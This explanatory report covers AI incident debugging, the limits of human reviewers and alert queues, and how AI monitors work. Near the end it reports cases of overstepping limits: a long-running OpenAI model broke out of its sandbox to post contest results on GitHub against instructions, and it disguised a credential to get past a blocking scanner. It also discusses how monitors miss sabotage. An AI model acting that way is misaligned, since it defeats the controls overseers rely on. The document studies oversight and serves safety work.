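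Morrison and colleagues built a computer model of how these patterns could arise. A simulated doctor starts with a first diagnosis and a confidence in it of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tests gradually produce evidence, but the doctor gives new evidence less weight as confidence rises, which allows confidence to rise further. Meanwhile, a rival diagnosis gains plausibility and replaces the first if it overtakes it. The researchers made the first three diagnoses wrong and the fourth right, then varied how strongly confidence reduced the weight of new evidence.

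When confirmation bias was strong, the doctor never left the first diagnosis. When it was weak, the doctor reached the correct fourth diagnosis but abandoned it before the tests could confirm it. With a moderate bias, the doctor rejected three wrong diagnoses and settled on the right one. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, a later paper on the same 39 doctors, therefore treats some confirmation bias as helpful.

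In the model, faster testing also led the doctor who had given up on the right answer back to it. The researchers designed the model to reproduce what Rudolph saw, so it can't prove that real doctors think this way. But testing speed probably matters for AI teams too. If every test takes a week, engineers will have a new theory before they have checked the old one.

### Anthropic's three server faults in 2025

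In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found it hard to distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three separate faults.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Main repair |
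|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

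At first the misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to its *load balancing*, the way it spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up questions were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of users of the programming agent Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

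Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with a change that seemed ordinary. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Limits on staff access to conversations made the faults harder to reproduce.

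The word-selection fault arose because engineers had only partly explained an older problem. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped on one type of chip, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers traced this to steps in the calculation that used different levels of precision and could produce different results for which token was most likely. They corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in the shortcut that finds the most likely tokens. This bug appeared only in certain conditions, and even turning on debugging tools could change its behavior.

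Anthropic revised its account as evidence came in. *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, shows that on 9 September the company reported resolving two faults and kept investigating. Three days later, after noticing user reports that matched one of these faults, it found that the fault also affected another model, Opus 3. Its final account covered three faults.

From the outside, the early weeks look like De Keyser and Woods's "everything is O.K." pattern. Staff were fixated only if they had evidence that should have changed their minds, and a small fault may barely change an average score.

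### How an average hides a small fault

Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so assume that a normal request succeeds 70% of the time and a misrouted one 50%. The loss of 20 percentage points is only an assumption. If a share *e* of requests goes astray, the average success rate falls by

*d* = 0.20 × *e*

At 0.8% exposure, the average falls by 0.16 points, from 70% to 69.84%. To detect the difference, a team would compare the live system with a sound version. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the drop if it is real. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations on a bell curve. With a baseline success rate *p*, the number of test items for each version is roughly

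*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average | Test items per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18%, the peak on Amazon's Bedrock service | 0.036 points | About 25 million |
| 0.8%, Anthropic's starting level | 0.16 points | About 1.3 million |
| 16%, the worst hour | 3.2 points | About 3,200 |
| 100%, testing only misrouted requests | 20 points | 80 to 90 |

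The formula divides by the square of *d*, so a twentyfold rise in exposure makes the required test 400 times smaller. Accounting for the slightly greater spread of results in the faulty version, which the formula ignores, would raise the 3,200 to about 3,300. Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. The test has to go through the live routing, because even a million questions sent to a correctly configured server would not reveal the fault.

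Under this assumption, an ordinary evaluation couldn't have detected the misrouting during most of August, so a team that trusted its scores wasn't ignoring evidence in them. By 31 August, a moderately large test on the live system could have found it. Users were better placed to notice the problem throughout, because someone stuck on a bad server experienced something close to what the last row of the table shows.

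### Three changes that looked like one decline

Users began complaining about Claude Code in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, none of which altered the model.

1. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses sometimes made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
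2. On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
3. On 16 April, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, unless the task needed more, 100 in a final reply. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

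The changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

When users said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic first added notices and controls to make the reasoning setting clearer. That would have solved the problem if users hadn't known they could change the setting. But most users stayed on the medium setting, and after more complaints Anthropic restored the higher default.

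Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to find. One ran only for employees and changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and unintentionally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

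In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to a user's detailed analysis. He described a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from view as "a UI-only change", meaning that it affected only the display. Anthropic doesn't say whether this was the display change that masked the bug, but a change that doesn't affect the model's reasoning can still mislead people looking for a fault.

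When several faults overlap, a correct repair can also seem to have failed. After Anthropic restored the reasoning setting on 7 April, users with the deletion bug would have found Claude forgetful for another three days. A team that expected a single cause might have concluded that the setting had never mattered. *Behind Human Error* lists deciding whether a problem has one cause or several as one of the difficulties that can lead to fixation.

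The length instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from Claude's standing instructions to see what each one did, and ran a wider range of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points from a baseline of 70%, detecting it would take about 3,700 test items per version by the formula above, so a smaller set could easily have missed it.

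### What had changed by the second case

Anthropic promised three main improvements in September 2025. It didn't say in its later account which of them were working by March 2026, though the account contains some clues.

| Promise in September 2025 | Evidence from the 2026 case |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones | Anthropic had already developed some in 2025, but its evaluations didn't initially reproduce the new problems |
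| Continuous quality evaluations on live systems | Not stated; Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the servers running the model were unaffected |
| Better tools for investigating user feedback without reducing privacy | Not stated; users' reports and reproducible examples were again what allowed staff to find the faults |

The quick check of the servers is consistent with Anthropic keeping its second promise, but other monitoring could explain it. In any case, the faults were in the servers in 2025 and in the software around the model in 2026. An evaluation that sends fresh questions straight to the model wouldn't include a programming session that had been idle for an hour.

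Repair times didn't clearly improve either. The misrouting lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix. In 2026, the length instruction lasted 4 days, the deletion bug 15 days, and the lower reasoning setting 34 days.

After the second case, Anthropic promised to have more employees use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release changes that might reduce intelligence more gradually. These measures fit what went wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also blames employees' use of different versions and evaluations that were too narrow.

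### Splitting reports and undoing changes

The dilution calculation supports splitting complaints by platform, model and date. In August 2025, a chart of daily Sonnet 4 complaints beside a list of that week's changes would have shown a jump on the day of the load-balancing change. Comparing servers would have been even better, since it could have reduced the number of test items needed from thousands to fewer than 100.

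However, splitting the data into groups produces false leads. If a team runs independent tests on 20 unaffected groups at the 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent problem. It should therefore check an apparent problem on new data before trying to explain it.

There is better direct evidence for removing changes one at a time, because it helped expose the length instruction. But this method can miss causes that have the same effect. If two instructions each make Claude too brief, removing only one may make no difference. Testing every pair would help, though ten instructions already give 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in total. Undoing a change can also uncover an older fault, as Anthropic's engineers learned when they removed the December workaround.

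### Fresh reviewers and assigned dissent

According to *Behind Human Error*, a person or team usually needs someone with a fresh point of view to break out of a fixation. Organisations have tried to arrange this by bringing in a person with a different background or by having some team members form their views separately. The evidence comes from studies of how people did or didn't correct their mistakes, so it doesn't show how often routinely adding a newcomer would help.

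In the Claude Code case, Stella Laurenzo independently analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. InfoQ reports that her findings closely matched the causes Anthropic identified, but doesn't confirm all her claims. Anthropic also tried automated reviewers on the code changes that had introduced the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic already knew these changes were faulty, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise on sound code.

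If no newcomer is available, a manager can assign someone to argue against the team's explanation. In a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people produced more and better solutions after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing an appointed devil's advocate. This suggests that an employee who already doubts the explanation would be a better choice.

A *premortem* asks people to imagine that a plan has failed and to explain why. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins reported in 2010 that it lowered people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary criticism did. Klein devised the method, and neither of their two experiments tested whether it helps a team find the cause of a fault sooner. Lower confidence would probably have helped Rudolph's fixated doctors, but it might have made the 17 vagabonds do worse.

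### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a more formal method, *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation, then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for the explanation they already like.

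Trials of analysis of competing hypotheses have found little benefit. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to work with or without the method. Those trained in it didn't follow all its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it might make judgements less consistent and less accurate.

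Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned ACH with colleagues who hadn't. The trained analysts were marginally less accurate, and their probabilities were less coherent, meaning they broke basic rules such as adding up to 100%. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* also reports no support for the claim that ACH improves such judgements. The ACH users in that study tended to give weight to evidence that fitted one explanation without properly considering how well it fitted the others.

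Part of the problem may be that the table treats its rows as independent. If ten users on the same faulty server complain, an analyst may enter ten items of evidence when there is only one. The method also doesn't require analysts to estimate the likelihood ratios that Bayes' rule needs.

These trials share several researchers, and they tested how people judge evidence supplied by someone else. Engineers can often produce new evidence, so they may benefit more from a list of explanations if they attach a test to each one. For example, if a server fault caused the complaints in August 2025, the same question would get worse answers from some servers than from others, whereas normal variation would leave the answers equally good everywhere.

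## How much can human reviewers watch?

Safety teams often depend on people reading a monitor's alerts to notice problems that need investigation. But a monitor can produce more alerts than any team could read, and reviewers overlook real problems in the alerts they do read.

### The alert load: an invented example

Suppose a company runs ten million sessions a day and one in 100,000, or 100 in total, is harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

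- Real alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Precision: 90/10,090 ≈ 0.9%
- Reading time at five minutes per alert: 10,090 × 5/60 ≈ 840 hours a day

If each reviewer reads for six hours a day, the company needs 140 reviewers. False alarms far outnumber real alerts even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9% of ordinary sessions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security research, describes this problem as a main cause of alert fatigue. A researcher named Axelsson formalised it more than two decades earlier.

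Five minutes is also optimistic for agents. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers took about 8 to 12 minutes to check each run of an industrial system, which would raise the daily load to between 1,350 and 2,000 hours. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words. Reading that much would take more than three hours, so the researchers had a model suggest where to look first. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), each annotator spent 25 to 50 hours checking every action and claim in 20 runs, or up to two and a half hours per run.

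### What a better filter saves, and what it costs

The company could raise the monitor's threshold, but under the bell-curve model of signal detection, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower recall from 90% to about 74%.

It could also add a second filter that examines only what the first one flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for its programming agent. A fast model first decides whether to block an action, and a slower pass with written reasoning then reconsiders the blocked ones. The second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but the share of overeager actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't mentioned, that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The second pass therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct alerts. The table applies those proportions to the invented company.

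| Set-up | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmful sessions missed | False alarms | Precision | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 90 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 840 |
| Higher threshold | 74 | 26 | 1,000 | 7% | 90 |
| Second filter | 80 | 20 | 470 | 15% | 46 |

In this example, the second filter does better than the higher threshold on every measure because it checks the evidence again, more carefully. But Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test on, so the true share of misses could plausibly be from 9% to 29%.

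### Attention over a long watch

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock-like dial for over two hours and report each time its hand made a double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews this experiment and the 75 years of research that followed. People detected fewer targets after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

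Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. In the early 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report doubtful signals. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that people got worse at telling signals from noise. A third possibility is that people look away or daydream part of the time. Clearer rules about what to flag might help reviewers who are reluctant to report doubtful cases, but not reviewers who are daydreaming.

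### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures of baggage for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. This may be partly because people who find nothing for a long time get quicker to answer "nothing there". In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention.

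In the original monitor's queue, about one alert in 112 is real, which is close to Wolfe's hardest condition. If reviewers missed 30% of the real alerts, they would find 63 of the 90. With the second filter, one alert in seven is real, and reviewers would have to find 79% of the 80 real alerts to reach the same total. If reviewers miss fewer problems when problems are more common, they could find as many with the filter as without it, even though it removes 10 real alerts.

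### Overlooking the unexpected

People can also look straight at something without noticing it. Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last scan contained an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

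Expertise does not always help reviewers notice problems. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that four radiologists saw the gorilla and none of the novices did, but also that expertise can make people more likely to miss something unexpected.

An emerging failure is by definition unexpected, so a reviewer who checks the shop's flagged conversations for insults may read an improper promise of a refund and still mark the conversation harmless. But a reviewer looking for one kind of harm may recognise a related one, whereas the gorilla in Drew's study had nothing to do with the radiologists' task.

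### Trusting the machine's work

People tend to accept the work of a machine that is usually right, even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that today's agents make it worse by asking users to approve one step after another.

To measure how carefully people read such requests, Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline Mackworth found, though the testers who had answered 50 requests may have differed from those who saw the command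 early.

Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so ordinary users might be more careful. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. The requested commands may be safer than the plans, or people may pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make.

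In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people with more time to check. Thirty-six Python programmers each supervised a coding agent through six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch, and the programmers knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

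An obvious failure seemed to make the reviewers more careful, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Supervision can help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent that used websites fell for manipulative designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks, but they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

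### Alert fatigue in security centres and hospitals

Security operations centres, whose analysts watch a company's networks for intruders, have dealt with long alert queues for years. In 2022, Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic published a study of analysts' views called *99% False Positives*. The figure reflects analysts' impressions rather than a measured rate, but it is close to the invented example, in which 99.1% of alerts are false.

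Reviewers who can't keep up leave some alerts unread. If the invented company had 20 reviewers instead of 140, they could read 1,440 alerts a day, or 14% of the queue. If they read in random order, they would read about 13 of the 90 real alerts.

A team can also silence a noisy rule by adding exceptions to it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examined collections of detection rules and found that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Suppose the shop's staff get tired of alerts about ordinary refunds and exclude every conversation that mentions a return. The queue gets shorter, but the monitor will miss some of the chatbot's improper promises, and may keep missing them for years after the staff have forgotten the exception.

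Hospitals have measured how staff respond to alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms from patient monitors in three Swedish emergency departments. On average, an alarm went off every 30 seconds in the two busier departments and every two minutes in the rural one. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms within 11 seconds and minor ones within 132 seconds.

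Responses were slower when alarms were more frequent, mainly for minor alarms. The typical response took one second longer for every 4.8 extra alarms per hour if the alarm was minor, and for every 128 if it was severe. Going from the rural rate to the busier one would therefore add about 19 seconds for minor alarms and less than one for severe ones. Staff seem to prioritize the worst alarms, which works well as long as the monitor classifies severity correctly.

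Removing needless alarms has worked better than trying to speed up responses. In *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, an American study, staff adjusted the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15%. Alarms that required no action fell by 43%, without compromising patients' safety. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, a controlled study, nurses with a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits more often than nurses without it, and their response times improved. But in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, responses in two intensive-care units got no faster after a programme to reduce fatigue.

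A 43% cut would help the invented company less than it helped the hospital. Reviewers would still face 5,700 false alarms and 480 hours of reading a day, and fewer than two in every 100 alerts would be real.

### How well do people read AI transcripts?

Unlike a movement on a dial, a transcript stays on the screen, so a reviewer can reread it, search it or ask a colleague. This should reduce misses from a moment's inattention. But a harmful action in a transcript may look like a sensible one, whereas a double step of a clock hand is unmistakable once seen.

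In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on records of AI safety experiments. A human researcher had carried out some of the experiments honestly and others with deliberate flaws that changed the conclusion. Twenty-five reviewers completed 104 audits, with 90 minutes of working time for each audit. They had AI assistance, could run their own experiments, and knew that about half the records contained sabotage.

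The reviewers did little better than chance. After 90 minutes, their median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones. If they had flagged every record they rated at 50% or more, they would have caught 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and wrongly flagged 17 of 49 honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of records contained sabotage, 1.6% of flags would be correct at those rates. Reviewers fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of their opportunities.

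The reviewers had plenty of time and expected to find sabotage in half the records, so neither a long queue nor rarity explains these results. Sabotage was hard to identify because honest research also contains errors, dead ends and odd choices, and more reviewers or shorter shifts wouldn't change that. The study is a hard case, though, because an expert produced all 12 sabotaged records and designed the flaws to escape notice. An agent that openly deletes a user's files leaves much plainer evidence.

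Reviewers may also become more lenient over months. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in public projects. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. The rise could reflect growing complacency, better agents, or reviewers learning which changes were safe. The study had no independent check of whether the approved code was correct.

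### The strain of disturbing material

Some reviewers and red-teamers spend their days reading descriptions of child abuse, torture or suicide. Most of the evidence about how this affects people comes from content moderators, who remove such material from websites.

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, 29% of moderators said that every day they saw content they found distressing. They reported more psychological distress than colleagues who saw it less often, and more *secondary trauma*, the symptoms people can develop from exposure to other people's suffering. Their general wellbeing scores didn't differ significantly. The survey can't show whether the content caused these differences, because people who are already distressed may find more of the same material upsetting.

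*AURA* (2024) studied several kinds of content workers, including red-teamers. Workers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness that lasted long after their exposure to harmful content. One could no longer watch television programmes involving crimes against children.

Unlike moderators, red-teamers also help create the disturbing material, often by playing an abuser or a person in danger. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this interaction carries its own risks to mental health, and that red-teamers who aren't full-time employees may lack access to care. Some protections for moderators won't suit this work. The people in *AURA* who worked longest without a break tended to find blurred images more useful, but blurring doesn't help a red-teamer who has to write the abuser's messages.

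*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) recommends learning from content moderation. Many large platforms were slow to protect their moderators, but most now offer mental health support and limit exposure to the worst material. Their experience is a reasonable starting point, though studies of moderators can't show how well the same measures protect red-teamers.

### Choosing what to read

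Most teams can't read every alert, so they rank them. Ranking by severity helps teams keep responding to known dangers, as in the Swedish hospitals, and an AI model can do some of the sorting. But the ranking reflects what the team already considers severe, so the shop's improper refunds would probably stay near the bottom.

Random samples can reveal problems that no monitor flags. They also give a fair estimate of how common a problem is, which alerts can't do because the monitor selects cases that look bad. *Transect* (2026), a tool for evaluating long agent runs, calculates its spot-check rate only from cases selected at random.

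Suppose seven of the company's reviewers together read 500 random sessions a day, or 15,000 a month. By the rule of three, in a month they would probably see any behaviour that occurs in more than 0.02% of sessions, if they recognised it. The known harmful sessions are one in 100,000, so the reviewers would come across one only about every 200 days.

Random samples are even less useful for checking the monitor's recall. The ten sessions it misses each day are among nearly ten million unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

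### Planted cases and second readers

Teams can measure misses with less work by planting test cases. If a manager slips 100 known failures into the queue and reviewers catch 70, their true detection rate for such cases is probably between 60% and 78%. Planted cases that resemble only old failures will overstate how well reviewers catch new ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether planted cases also make people more alert. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

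Planting enough cases to make problems common would also add to reviewers' reading time. To raise the share of real or planted failures from 0.9% to 10%, the invented company would need about 1,020 planted cases a day, which would add 85 hours of reading each day. A few dozen planted cases would be enough to measure reviewers' performance.

A second reviewer might help more with difficult transcripts. In the sabotage study, single reviewers averaged 22% at identifying flaws, with half credit for partial answers. The average rose to 34% when Shenoy and colleagues took the better of two reviewers' answers for each flaw. A real team would gain less because it wouldn't know which answer was better. Reading every case twice would also double the hours.

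### Shifts, rotation and feedback

Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks for people who oversee agents, but they haven't tested these measures. The best support for them comes from vigilance experiments. In one, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection.

Mackworth's half hour is not a safe rule for reading transcripts. In the sabotage study, reviewers were at chance after 30 minutes and slightly better after 90, although the improvement could be luck. A reviewer who has to drop a complicated case after half an hour may never understand it. A team could instead schedule breaks within long cases and use planted cases to check whether detection falls as a shift goes on. Rotating reviewers also limits each person's exposure to disturbing material.

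Feedback helped Mackworth's observers, and it may help people who check an agent's work. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first solutions. Practice could explain some of the gain. Their confidence stayed about the same, so managers can't rely on it to judge quality. Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked each case would be more useful, because the programmers rated their own thoroughness higher when they caught a defect than when they missed one.

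### Time for unexplained observations

A reviewer who has to clear 72 alerts a day has little reason to spend an hour on something odd that fits no category. A team could, for example, free two of its 20 reviewers each day to follow up strange cases and read random sessions without a checklist. In the invented company, this would reduce the alerts read from 1,440 to about 1,300 a day. If reviewers read the alerts in random order, they would reach about one fewer real alert a day.

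The evidence for this practice is thin. Drew's experiment shows that people doing a narrow task can miss something obvious, but the researchers didn't test whether a freer search would have revealed it. OpenAI's goblins are a more encouraging example, because staff first counted them after a researcher noticed a few and asked for a count.

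## How well do AI monitors do the watching?

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check what another has done. A language-model monitor can read every session, and its attention doesn't fade after half an hour. It still misses problems and raises false alarms, and people have to read many sessions to find out how often.

### From transcript to alert

Suppose the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds by itself, which makes the chatbot an agent. A monitor like those described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) would process each session in five steps.

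1. Software collects the record. It contains the customer's messages, the agent's replies and chain of thought, its *tool calls* (such as the command that issues a refund) and their results.
2. A cheap check covers everything. OpenAI uses *activation classifiers*, detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, and runs them on every token the model produces.
3. If the cheap check finds something, a more powerful model reads the whole sequence. OpenAI's looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards.
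4. The monitor assigns a category and a severity. OpenAI has 11 categories and a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 means that it forms part of a broader misaligned plan.
5. Software alerts people or pauses the session.

For internal runs, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects something concerning. The most urgent alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because doubtful cases end in a pause, but an agent may keep working for an hour after the detection. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

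### Summaries of summaries

Some harm becomes visible only across many sessions. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or cheating advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns.

A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens about what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then summarise them together, usually for a single user. This second summary describes the types of use, analyses possible harms, assigns a harm level and cites typical interactions. A reviewer who agrees that it suggests a violation opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.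 Clio, by contrast, looks for patterns across many users.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. But if 2% leave out something important, a user with 200 interactions will have about four incomplete summaries, and reviewers open the originals only when the user-level summary looks worrying. Sumers and colleagues found user-level summaries highly reliable in practice. However, they don't publish precision or recall for these summaries, which they say are harder to check because they draw broader inferences.

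### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had to start monitoring whole sequences after it gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model's persistence also led to failures that the company's evaluations hadn't covered.

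In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's rules required submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

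In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it disguised the credential and continued. The scanner checked each step separately, and each step could look acceptable on its own. A monitor reading the whole record would have had clear evidence, because the model had written, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was getting around the scanner.

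OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations, and trained the model to retain its instructions better, because its models had tended to lose them during long runs. It also built a monitor that reads the entire sequence of actions and can pause a session. When it does, the user reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, and a stricter judge might have rated it more severe. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it replayed or what share the monitor caught, and the model didn't always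 repeat its earlier misbehaviour. The test therefore shows that monitoring improved, but not how good it is.

By 20 July 2026, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. On the same day, it determined that agents in its security evaluations had probably taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. Those evaluations ran without its production safeguards, which OpenAI says would have detected the attack.

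### Planted cases and real tasks

Researchers usually measure a monitor's recall on cases they planted, because they know the right answers. In OpenAI's standard tests of GPT-6 Astra, Astra performed a task and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. Sol saw only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or the full record. Sol did substantially better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. It also tended to do better when the reasoning was longer.

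OpenAI scores these tests with a measure called g-mean². If *r* is the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, it is

g-mean² = *r*(1 − *f*)

This score works for comparing models, but it is little help in estimating how many reviewers a company needs. The monitor at the invented company with ten million daily sessions had 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it would score 0.899. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the score would fall only to 0.891, but false alarms would rise from 10,000 a day to 100,000.

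The answers used to score a monitor can also be wrong. When OpenAI's staff read the monitor's apparent misses in a test about asking users for consent, they found that most came from flaws in the test. For example, the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operation needed the user's approval.

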